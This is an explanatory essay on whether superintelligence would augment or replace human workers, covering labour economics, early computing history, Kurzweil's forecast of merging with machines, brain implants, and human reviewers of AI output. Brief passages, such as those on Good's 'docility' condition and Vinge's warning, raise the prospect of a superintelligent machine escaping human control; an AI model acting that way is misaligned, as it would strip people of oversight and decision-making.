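# Would Superintelligence Augment People or Replace Them?

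## What does it mean for superintelligence to augment or replace people?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every cognitive domain. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it would augment people or replace them. Augmentation means that superintelligence would work like a very powerful tool, and people would understand more, earn more and get more done with it than without it. Replacement means that it would take over the work, and perhaps the decisions too, until human effort hardly affected how things turned out. Replacement of people in a particular task is called automation. Computer scientists were already having this argument in 1960, and much of it depends on what exactly the machine is supposed to replace.

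### AGI and superintelligence

Discussion usually starts from a nearer milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people do. Researchers disagree about how capable such a system must be. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, tested across ten groups of abilities taken from research on human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require only roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They add that current models already beat people at many things without being general, so the first system to count as AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start.

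Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) would drop the term. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they doubt that humans are general and would rather aim for specialised systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do. This changes little about who gets replaced, because an economy full of superhuman specialists could leave people as little to do as a single superhuman generalist would.

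*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as any intellect significantly superior to humanity in all practical and relevant domains, including social skills and general wisdom. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues that rates AI systems by percentile. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

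Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and no machine could meet the standard.

The same authors considered a "human obsolescence" definition that would have settled much of the question in advance. Under it, an AI is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They decline to use this definition for two reasons. First, if people can use AI to raise their own abilities far into the superintelligent range, the definition might set a much higher bar than intended. Second, even a machine that gains nothing from human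 thinking still needs people to direct it towards results that people find useful and worthwhile. The second reason seems to show only that the work would still be done for people, as it is for customers. It doesn't show that anyone would pay them or let them decide much.

### Tasks, jobs and labour as a whole

"Replace" can apply to a task, a job, or human labour as a whole, and a claim that is true of one can be false of the others. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone into getting into a position to think. He searched for information, converted other people's measurements into comparable form, and spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once they were finished. A computer that plots the graphs replaces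 a person at that task but augments the scientist, who can spend those hours on work that needs a scientist. Licklider also spent hours telling an assistant how to plot, and if an assistant did little else, the same computer would replace that assistant's job.

Whether a machine augments or replaces people depends on its design as well as its abilities. Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist writing in 2026, imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had to train coding agents to produce only binaries, files that a computer can run but a person cannot read. Software engineers could not follow the agents' work or build on it, so the agents would replace them. Real coding agents are about as good at making software, but they write source code, which engineers can inspect, correct and extend.

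The claim that AI would replace human labour as a whole is much larger, and reaching AGI would not by itself establish it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI, and that a high score does not directly predict automation. Their tests leave out physical skill and most specialised professional know-how.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises one precise version of the larger claim, a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the model, bottleneck work is work that must expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. Once machines can do all of it, output grows with compute (the computing capacity available to run AI), and raising living standards no longer requires human effort. In Restrepo's phrase, "we won't be missed," though people might well still have jobs and wages in such an economy.

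*Some Simple Economics of AGI* itself reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if firms scale up AI agents faster than people can check them, the economy will fill with output that only appears useful, so people will be needed to set aims, verify results and carry liability. But people will be needed for verification only while they can check the work better or more cheaply than another machine can, and superintelligence as defined above puts this in doubt. The case for human liability is stronger, since the law decides who bears it.

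### Four things a person could lose

Most people's first worry about replacement is pay, but *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists some of the other things work provides: structure for one's time, identity, social connection, status, skill, a sense of contributing, and bargaining power. On that view, counting jobs is not enough to judge how people are faring, because losing paid tasks is different from losing a valued role.

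People could lose four distinct things to superintelligence: their income, a useful function that others depend on, control over decisions (both private choices and a share in running institutions), and a sense of purpose.

People can already have some of these without the others. A rentier, someone who lives on rent or dividends, has income and often plenty of control, but no productive function. Someone who looks after an ageing parent without pay has a function, and quite possibly a purpose, but no income from it. An heir whose trustees make every decision is rich but has little control. Licklider noticed another combination in the large computer-centred control systems of the 1950s, whose operators, he wrote, were "there more to help than to be helped." They had jobs and the systems needed them, but mainly for functions that engineers had found infeasible to automate.

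People who are replaced can lose their income, their function and their bargaining power, and a remedy for one loss may do nothing for another. A government that sent everyone a monthly payment would replace their income without giving them back a function. One loss can also cause another. Workers have bargaining power partly because they can stop working. If nobody needed their work, they could not use that threat, and they would depend on the goodwill of whoever makes the payments. Someone who loses a job to a machine today can usually look for another, but that would no longer be an option if machines replaced labour as a whole.

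### Complements, substitutes and the labour share

Economists describe the first of these losses using the terms "complement" and "substitute". An input is a complement to labour if more of it raises the value of labour, and a substitute if more of it lowers that value. This value is labour's marginal product, the extra output that one more worker or one more hour of work adds. In a competitive market, pay tends towards it, because a firm that paid more would lose money on the hire and a firm that paid less would lose the worker to a rival.

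Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe a toy economy of six coders, each with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing. A firm's productivity depends on the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and writing skills, a kind of average that one low value pulls down sharply. For coders alone it is 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and each coder earns 1.49 units. Then six writers arrive, each with a skill of 1 at coding and 9 at writing. Mixed teams average 5 at both skills, so the harmonic mean is also 5, and each coder now earns 4.13. The coders' pay nearly triples, though their skills haven't changed, because the writers complement them.

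The same example can also show AI as a substitute. Suppose an AI agent has exactly a coder's skills and each copy costs 1 unit to run. No firm would then pay a human coder more than 1, however good the coder was. The writers, though, would gain. A team of three writers and three AI coders would take in the same 24.8 units as the old team of six people, spend 3 on computing, and have 21.8 left, which is more than 7 for each writer. The agent is a substitute for the coders and a complement to the writers. Output per human worker has gone up while the value of adding a human coder has gone down, so you cannot tell from average productivity whether a technology is good for workers' pay.

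The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. It was 100 per cent in the all-human team and is about 88 per cent in the mixed one, with the rest going to whoever supplies the computing. So the labour share can fall while some workers grow richer. If firms could also run an agent with a writer's skills at the same price, the writers' advantage would vanish as well. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as both capital and "synthetic labor", because firms own and accumulate it as they do machinery, and it performs tasks that people used to be paid to do. The income from those tasks then goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers.

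### Where the question came from

Licklider kept his log to argue for a partnership. He hoped that people and computers would soon think together, with people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses and judging the results while machines did the routine work. He called this symbiosis, after the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. But he expected the partnership to fill only an interim, and conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that the interim would end around 1980, which would have left about 15 years to use the partnership. Licklider said those 15 years might be 10 or 500.

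*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gave the idea its name and a more ambitious form. Engelbart defined augmenting a person's intellect as increasing their ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. In his example, an architect designs a building for a steep hillside at a screen three feet across. The computer redraws the excavation, keeps the lists of specifications, and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart called the computer the architect's "clerk", which was also the name of a human occupation. He counted computers as one of four means of augmentation, alongside language, methods of working and training, and wanted to improve all four together as a single system.

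*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) made the classic case for replacement three years later. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good, a statistician, welcomed the prospect and thought human survival depended on building the machine early. But his condition of docility matters a great deal, because without it people would lose control as well as the work of invention.

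In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had passed over the worst outcome, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected automation to take higher- and higher-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" arrived. He also proposed another route to superintelligence, Intelligence Amplification, through better networks, interfaces and human–computer teams, and eventually direct links to the brain. He argued that this should be easier than building a mind from scratch, because human evolution has already solved the hardest development problems. He had hoped it would also be safer but became unsure, because amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" with the competitive instincts of an animal that evolved by fighting. Ray Kurzweil later made a much more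 hopeful forecast based on people merging with machines.

The field is still split between the two traditions. Unger and Narayanan, who side with Engelbart's, think the dominant programme in Silicon Valley treats AI almost entirely as a project to automate human labour.

### What AI could do at the end of 2026

These arguments are much less hypothetical than when Licklider and Good made them. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which led on nearly all the benchmarks the company tested and was particularly strong in software engineering, knowledge work, vision and scientific research. Stronger models have followed. Genewein and colleagues report that AI runs using large amounts of computing have proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. Such runs have also moved a 500,000-line program from one programming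 language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The figures for long tasks are rough because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

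Whether a firm replaces people with AI depends on cost as much as on ability, and cost is also falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, a run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Imas and colleagues judge that models now match or exceed people in many domains but are still fairly poor at working with one another, which they think is one reason the effects on employment have so far been small.

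## Could people keep up by merging with machines, as Kurzweil predicts?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works on AI at Google, expects people to keep up with superintelligence by becoming part of it. Vinge had listed direct links to the brain as one route to greater intelligence in 1993. Kurzweil added a timetable in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept its main dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). If he is right, people won't face a choice between augmentation and replacement, because whatever does the work will be an augmented person.

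Kurzweil calls the turning point the Singularity, after the physics term for the centre of a black hole. He uses it as a metaphor for a change so large that people with today's minds can't picture what comes after it.

### The argument step by step

1. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, because each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. By the count in his 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, after inflation, and the amount doubles about every sixteen months.
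2. Cheap computing brings human-level AI by 2029. Kurzweil's criterion is a demanding version of Alan Turing's test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. A machine that passes will have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away. So by then, he reasons, AI will be far ahead of the best people in most fields.
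3. In the 2030s, new devices connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. In a 2024 interview that PC Gamer quotes, Kurzweil said that these would ultimately be nanobots, robots the size of molecules that enter the brain through its capillaries.
4. The machine part of the mind outgrows the biological part. Neurons run at a few hundred cycles per second and chips at several billion, and the brain's capacity is more or less fixed while the computers keep improving. Kurzweil expects the machine part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the link exists.
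5. By 2045 people have extended their minds "many millions-fold", which is the Singularity.

Kurzweil concludes that AI will be "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor. This depends on his view of how the neocortex works. According to a review for the Cato Institute, he sees it as a simple module of about 100 neurons, repeated many times and stacked in levels. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the higher levels handle more abstract ones. Computers in the cloud would add further levels on top. A person would think with the new levels as they think with the old ones, so there would be no separate AI to compete with. Nautilus quotes him as writing that once AIs are part of us, "it is we who will be doing those things."

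In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted Kurzweil on whether people can and should merge with AI. He said that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, that "it did not come from Mars", and that this is a way of expanding who we are. (He advises Subsense, a company that works on brain–computer interfaces, so he has a stake in the answer.) His claim here is much weaker than the one in his books. People also created the power loom, and that did nothing for the hand-loom weavers who lost their trade to it. AI can be part of a particular person only if that person is connected to it in some way that matters, so the argument depends heavily on the interface.

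### Jobs before the merger

The merger would come too late to save many jobs, as Kurzweil acknowledges. According to the Cato Institute's review, he cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could automate 63 per cent of working time in developed economies. McKinsey expected half of that change to take until 2045, but Kurzweil thinks that fast adoption could bring it by 2030 and that many workers would be unable to retrain in time. He expects new kinds of job to appear, as they did after earlier inventions. He also expects AI to make society rich enough to afford a stronger safety net, including a basic income, for people who can't move into those jobs.

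Kurzweil accepts that the payments would not replace the sense of purpose that a job gives people. According to a summary of the book's ideas for the Next Big Idea Club, the main struggle in an age of abundance is for purpose and meaning. By his dates, someone who lost their job in 2030 would live on the safety net for between a few years and fifteen years, waiting for the enhancement that would make them useful again. Whether they ever got it would depend on the rest of his forecast being right.

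### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil thinks the world has kept to his schedule, and his older forecasts are specific enough to check. His best is the date for human-level AI. He has predicted it for 2029 since 1999, when many observers thought machines would never reach that level. As late as 2018, a survey of AI experts put the date around 2060. By May 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus had converged on 2029, and they later moved their forecast to as early as 2026. Given what AI systems could do by the end of 2026, Kurzweil's date now looks cautious, if anything.

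Kurzweil was roughly right that computing per dollar would grow exponentially, but it grew a good deal more slowly than he had said. In *A singularity q + a*, an essay that accompanied his 2005 book, he said that the power of information technologies, including computing per dollar, doubled about every year. Over eighteen years, that would multiply computing per dollar by 2^18, or about 262,000. He later put the increase at 11,200 times, about a twenty-third of that, which fits a doubling every sixteen months. Progress in AI has more than made up the difference, if Genewein and colleagues are right that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold every year.

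His forecasts about biotechnology, nanotechnology and brain modelling have been less accurate. In the 2005 essay he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, letting people overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. In the 2024 book he expects this by the end of the 2030s. He expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, with cheap table-top devices that could make almost anything, but now expects it to mature in the 2030s. He also called it "conservative" to think that scientists would have effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s, and they don't. TIME recalls a smaller miss, his forecast that speech-to-text would dominate writing by 2009.

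Kurzweil predicted AI's progress early and correctly, but biology and nanotechnology are a decade or two behind his predictions. The merger needs all three. If AI arrives on time and nanobots arrive twenty years late, people will spend those twenty years unenhanced alongside a superintelligence.

Kurzweil defends his method by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict a single project, he says, or the path of a single molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is very regular. He told Fortune (2017) that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had no effect on the smooth curves of technology. This is a fair defence of forecasts about the price of computing, which averages over thousands of projects. It applies less well to a safe, two-way link between a healthy person's neocortex and a data centre, which is much closer to a single project.

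### Would the interfaces arrive in time?

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level in 2029 and that people's brains will be linked to the cloud some time in the 2030s, so even on his account AI will be ahead of everyone for a while. He thinks this order helps, because he expects people to use superhuman AI to engineer the interfaces.

That may well speed things up, but it means that merging can't be what keeps AI under control at first. During the gap, people would rely on machines more intelligent than they are to design devices for their brains. Good's condition that the machine be docile would have to hold before anybody merged. Kurzweil came close to this problem in the 2005 essay. Asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, he said that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". He added that history teaches that the more intelligent civilisation prevails, which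 is not reassuring if people are the less intelligent side. He says he has a fuller strategy for unfriendly AI, which he kept for the book.

Existing interfaces are at an early stage. The best known is Telepathy, made by Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. A surgical robot places the implant in the brain, where it records neurons in the areas that control the hands and arms. Software turns their activity into computer commands. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's announcements, reports 21 participants at the end of January 2026. Trials are open in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, and no health regulator has approved the device. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) cites a social media post that puts the number at 26 by June.

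These users have gained a lot. Noland Arbaugh, the first user, is quadriplegic and has gone back to school to study neuroscience. A medical student uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day, and a participant called Nick has eaten with a robotic arm. After some of the implant's threads retracted in Arbaugh's brain, the company changed its methods. It reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and no serious harm from the device.

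Researchers rate brain-computer interfaces in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. In 2017 three volunteers in a Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant had moved a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, according to Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record", 2026). An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, so the best implant is now slightly faster. That is remarkable for someone who can't move their hands, but of little use to people who can already use a mouse. The best rate has increased about threefold since 2017, though the comparison is rough because the devices and tasks differ. A technology that doubled every sixteen months would have improved more than a hundredfold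 in those nine years.

Speech through brain implants is improving too. Neuralink's speech trial has reached 75 words per minute, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), which stresses that the prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another team's implant, which let a paralysed person type 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong.

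All of these devices read the movements a user is trying to make with their hands or mouth. None of them adds to the user's knowledge or improves their reasoning, and Kurzweil's link would have to do both. He can point to implants that partly replace the hippocampus, which the brain uses to form memories. But the nanobots that would make such things routine don't exist, as Sam Kean notes in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*.

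Kurzweil's claim that AI will speed up interfaces already has some support. Neuralink trained its decoding software on 50,000 hours of brain signals and cut the device's calibration time several-fold, according to Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*. But this speeds up only the software part of the problem. Farming has no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors that made chips cheap, and Kean points out that tomatoes still need their full time to grow. Similarly, a drug that looks good on a computer still has to be tested in living creatures.

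Kurzweil answers that simulation will replace more and more of this testing. In a 2017 essay against the idea of superhuman AI, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that a simulation can run faster than a body only because it leaves something out, so people still have to check it against real tissue, which takes time. The checks would be unusually slow for an implant in healthy people, since regulators would presumably want years of safety data before allowing surgery or nanobots in their brains. It seems very likely that AI will pass people at most cognitive work well before such a link is available, and it has already passed them at a good deal of it.

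### Ten bits per second

Musk said in 2024 that Neuralink would beat existing speed records by orders of magnitude, and on 30 October 2026 he posted that Telepathy's output bandwidth would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have argued that the hands and mouth aren't what slows people down. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimated that people express about 10 bits of information per second in many different activities.

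A very good typist manages 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader could guess most letters from the ones before, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. By the same conversion, the 75 words per minute in Neuralink's speech trial come to about 6 bits per second. The senses take in something like a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly all of what reaches it and chooses its actions at a tiny fraction of that rate.

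A faster connection between brain and computer won't help if choosing is the slow part. Zheng and Meister applied this reasoning to Musk. They predicted that his brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, replied in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the estimate counts deliberate choices but leaves out the rapid unconscious control of the body, such as the constant corrections that keep a walker upright. This is a good objection to using the number as a measure of the whole brain, and it would matter to someone who wanted to drive a robotic body by thought. It matters less for Musk's purpose, because consulting or directing an AI requires deliberately deciding what to ask.

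Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, reports in *Think Fast* that its implant transfers over 200 bits per second. The company measured this by playing sounds to sheep and identifying the sounds from activity in their auditory cortex. So electrodes and decoders can carry far more than 10 bits per second. But the information came in through the sheep's ears, and the experiment didn't measure how fast a person could produce decisions to send.

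The limit of ten bits per second may not matter much. A twelve-word instruction to an AI agent contains about 60 bits. Someone as fast as Zheng and Meister's typist could type it in about six seconds, and may get back a day or more of skilled work. Ten bits per second is fast enough for telling a machine what you want, provided that you know what you want and can recognise it when you get it, but it is much too slow for following everything the machine does. An implant that only let people give instructions faster would improve something that is already fast enough.

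Kurzweil wants more of the thinking to happen in the added levels of the neocortex, while Musk's aim is mainly to let people send their thoughts out faster. Under Kurzweil's plan, a person could act as slowly as ever but draw on vastly more thought. That avoids the objection about output, but nearly all of the thinking would then happen in the machine.

### What would the biological part add?

If the machine part has a thousand times the capacity of the biological brain, the brain supplies about 0.1 per cent of the combined mind's capacity. At a million times, it supplies 0.0001 per cent. A tiny part can still matter if the rest can't do without it, so the fair test is how much the mind would lose without the biological part. If it would lose almost nothing, the machine part meets the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues declined to use, under which an AI performs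 about as well alone as it does with people.

Bostrom made the classic case against brain-computer interfaces as a route to superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). He began with the risks of implanting electrodes in the brain, which include infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. He then argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits more cheaply through their existing senses. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a visual cortex that is very good at interpreting them. Sending in more data wouldn't make people think faster unless somebody also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up most of the brain. That would require a prosthesis for the whole brain, which would amount to artificial general intelligence. Anyone who had that could run it on a computer outside the body, without surgery.

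He also doubted that people could download knowledge. Computers store files in standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so a device would have to learn to translate for each user separately. Kean makes a similar point with an example from Kurzweil's book. In 2011 IBM's program Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its second and third guesses were often absurd. For a clue describing the European Parliament, its first answer was right, but its third was "universal suffrage". Kurzweil himself infers that Watson thought in a way quite alien to ours, and Kean asks why anyone should expect more than a jumble from plugging a brain into such a machine.

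Kurzweil answers some of these objections. He expects nanobots to remove the need for surgery, though Kean does not consider them noninvasive if they might also replace our blood supply. On the alien format, Kurzweil argues that deep learning is re-creating the powers of the neocortex, so the cloud levels would be the same sort of thing as the biological ones. This is plausible as an aim, but it fits poorly with his remarks about Watson.

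Kurzweil agrees with Bostrom's main point, that the machine would do the thinking. In 2005 he wrote that the nonbiological part of our intelligence would predominate in the 2030s, and in 2024 that by the late 2030s "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological." He denies that this is a loss, because in his view the machine part is also you.

Even if he is right about that, a firm that could rent the cloud levels by themselves would have no reason to pay extra for a set attached to a person, unless the person added something the firm couldn't get elsewhere. Merged people would earn a living from the machine part only if they owned it, in which case their income would come from capital. They wouldn't need to merge for that, since someone with no implant could own the same computers and collect the same rent.

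The biological brain might supply a merged person's aims, while the new levels worked out how to achieve them. A mind needs some reason to prefer one result to another, so this is perhaps the most important role. But it is also roughly what people do when they give instructions to a separate AI system, and 10 bits per second seems to be enough for that.

### Would the merged person still be you?

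Kurzweil's defence depends on the claim that the enlarged mind belongs to the same person, which the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who adds a microchip to improve their working memory, then years later another to connect to the internet, and then keeps going. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. In a passage that Fortune printed beside Kurzweil's in November 2026, she warns that people who enhance themselves radically may end their own lives without knowing it.

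Kurzweil replies that a person is a pattern. His short essay *Who am I?* (2002) sets out the reasoning and a problem with it. The particles in his body are replaced within weeks, so he can't be the particles. The way they are organised lasts, like the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. This pattern changes too, but slowly, and each version continues the one before.

Kurzweil then raises a difficulty for his own view. Suppose someone scans him in his sleep and builds a perfect copy. The copy shares his pattern but is someone else, since he is still there and may never learn that it exists. If the scanners then destroyed the original, that would be the end of him, however convincing the copy was. But replacing his parts one at a time leads to the same final state, with a new Kurzweil and no old one, so gradual replacement must be the end of him as well. Yet natural processes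 already replace his parts gradually and constantly. He leaves the puzzle open and calls it the ultimate ontological question.

By that reasoning, the digital copies he now forecasts wouldn't save anyone either. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that he expects people to build simulations from someone's messages, photographs and videos by the end of this decade, which he calls "You 2". A You 2 might comfort a family, but the person it copies would still be dead.

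Kurzweil has a better case for merging than for copying, since the original brain stays and only gains parts. His strongest point is that anyone who thinks gradual replacement ends a person has to explain why eating and breathing, which also gradually replace the body's matter, don't. In Nautilus, Schneider calls this view patternism and replies that metabolism keeps the pattern, while enhancement is meant to change it. A patternist therefore has to say how much change a person can survive, and she doesn't think that Kurzweil or Bostrom, who has taken a similar view, has a satisfactory answer.

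The speed of the change makes it harder for Kurzweil to argue that the person would survive. He compares a person to a pattern that shifts slowly, but he has also said that nonbiological intelligence doubles every year. At that rate, the original mind would be about one part in a thousand of the whole after ten years. A slower or smaller enhancement, such as the memory chip alone, looks much safer, and most people would probably say that its user had survived.

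Schneider isn't against enhancement altogether. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, borrow the historian Michael Bess's phrase "Jetsons Fallacy" for stories in which AI changes everything except the human brain, and they think AI will probably change the brain too. Schneider objects to leaving the matter to AI companies and thinks individuals and the wider culture should decide. Nobody has shown that radical merging kills the person who does it, and it isn't obvious what evidence could. If Schneider is right, though, radical merging would replace people, even if they consented to it.

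### Critics who reject the goal

Other critics object to merging even if it works. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres mainly criticizes Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI. Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post that humanity will be the first species to design its own descendants, and that we can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away or work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one.) In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres finds the later statement hard to believe because Altman has also said he would love to upload his brain to the cloud, and has signed up with a company that hopes to upload it when he dies.

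Torres asks who would own the computers that run digital minds and who would be allowed to join, and expects billionaires to keep everyone else out. Uploaded minds would also have no bodies and could share memories at will, and Torres would count them as a new species because they would be so different from us. On this view, even a successful merger would end humanity in its present form.

Some of this applies to uploading but not to Kurzweil's link, which lets people keep their bodies. The question of ownership applies to both. Kurzweil answered a version of it in 2005, saying that only the rich can afford new technologies while they work badly, and that they are cheap by the time they work well. He expected the price of information technology to keep halving every year or faster, and the delay between the first buyers and everyone else to shrink from about ten years to two or three by the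 mid-2020s. Mobile phones, his main example, did spread to most of the world.

Unlike a phone, a mental enhancement could make its owner much better at getting the next one. If the capacity of enhanced minds doubled every year, a delay of two or three years would leave late adopters four to eight times behind for as long as the doubling lasted, and the people in front might use their lead to stay there. This is Vinge's old worry about a sinister elite. Falling prices also don't determine who runs the servers. Someone who did most of their thinking on rented computers would depend on the owner of those computers in a way that no phone user does, and Kurzweil's reply doesn't address this.

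The Nation article also quotes a harsher line from Kurzweil, that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate." Torres reads this as an ultimatum. Kurzweil may have meant it only as a prediction, but people don't have much of a choice if refusing means dying out. He doesn't think the change would feel forced. In 2005 he expected it to come in many small steps, each seemingly benign, and he pointed out that people had objected to the plough too. He also denies that enhancement would end humanity, because he defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations. By that definition no amount of change could count as a loss, so the definition is convenient but not very persuasive to people worried about losing something.

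### A millionfold of what?

Kelly doubts that the central number, a millionfold increase in intelligence, means anything. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, rather than a single quantity like loudness. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus in order of intelligence. If there is no single scale, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning either.

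Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by moving up a hierarchy of levels. Each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last, so exponential progress in those adds levels at a steady pace. He thought AI wasn't many levels short of the neocortex, and kept his date of 2029. That is reasonable for 2029, but it undercuts his forecast for 2045. If each level took, say, ten times as much computing as the one below, a millionfold increase would add six levels. That might be a tremendous gain, but it wouldn't make anybody a million times more intelligent.

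Some of Kelly's other claims have held up less well. He wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of exponential growth in what AI could do, as opposed to the resources that went into it. METR has since found some evidence, as the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling steadily. Superintelligence also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, since a machine could be compared with the best people in each domain separately and beat them in nearly all. Kelly thought that no one machine would ever do this, just as no one machine outdoes an average person at everything physical. But a set of specialised machines could displace people just as thoroughly.

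His positive suggestion has held up better. He thinks AI is valuable chiefly because it thinks differently from us, and that solving some of the hardest problems may require first inventing a new way of thinking and then combining it with our own. People can already try the second step by working with a separate AI system, without a brain implant.

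## Do people working with AI outperform AI alone?

Kelly hoped that people and AI would solve together what neither could solve alone. Researchers have tested versions of this idea more than a hundred times, and the results depend heavily on what they compare. A person with an AI system usually beats a person without one, and many studies make only that comparison. But if the AI system does even better alone, an employer who cares only about results has no reason to keep the person.

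### When a human reviewer helps

Usually the AI proposes an answer and a person accepts or changes it. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The person corrects a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. The team is then right with probability a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c, which is higher than a only if

(1 − a)c > af.

A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of errors and spoils 3 per cent of correct answers would improve on an AI that is 80 per cent accurate, but not on one that is 95 per cent accurate. In 1,000 cases, the first AI makes 200 mistakes. The reviewer fixes 80 of them and spoils 24 of the 800 correct answers, so the team reaches 85.6 per cent. With the second AI, the reviewer fixes only 20 mistakes and spoils 28 or 29 correct answers, so the team reaches 94.15 per cent, a little worse than the AI alone. The reviewer is just as good in both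 cases, but the better AI leaves fewer mistakes to fix. The break-even accuracy is c/(c + f), where c is the share of errors corrected and f is the share of correct answers spoiled, which here gives about 93 per cent. This reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about one correct answer in 250 to improve on an AI that is 99 per cent accurate.

This probably still overstates the reviewer's value, because it keeps c fixed. As AI improves, it is likely to stop making obvious mistakes first, and those are the ones people catch. If c fell to 10 per cent, the break-even point would drop to about 77 per cent.

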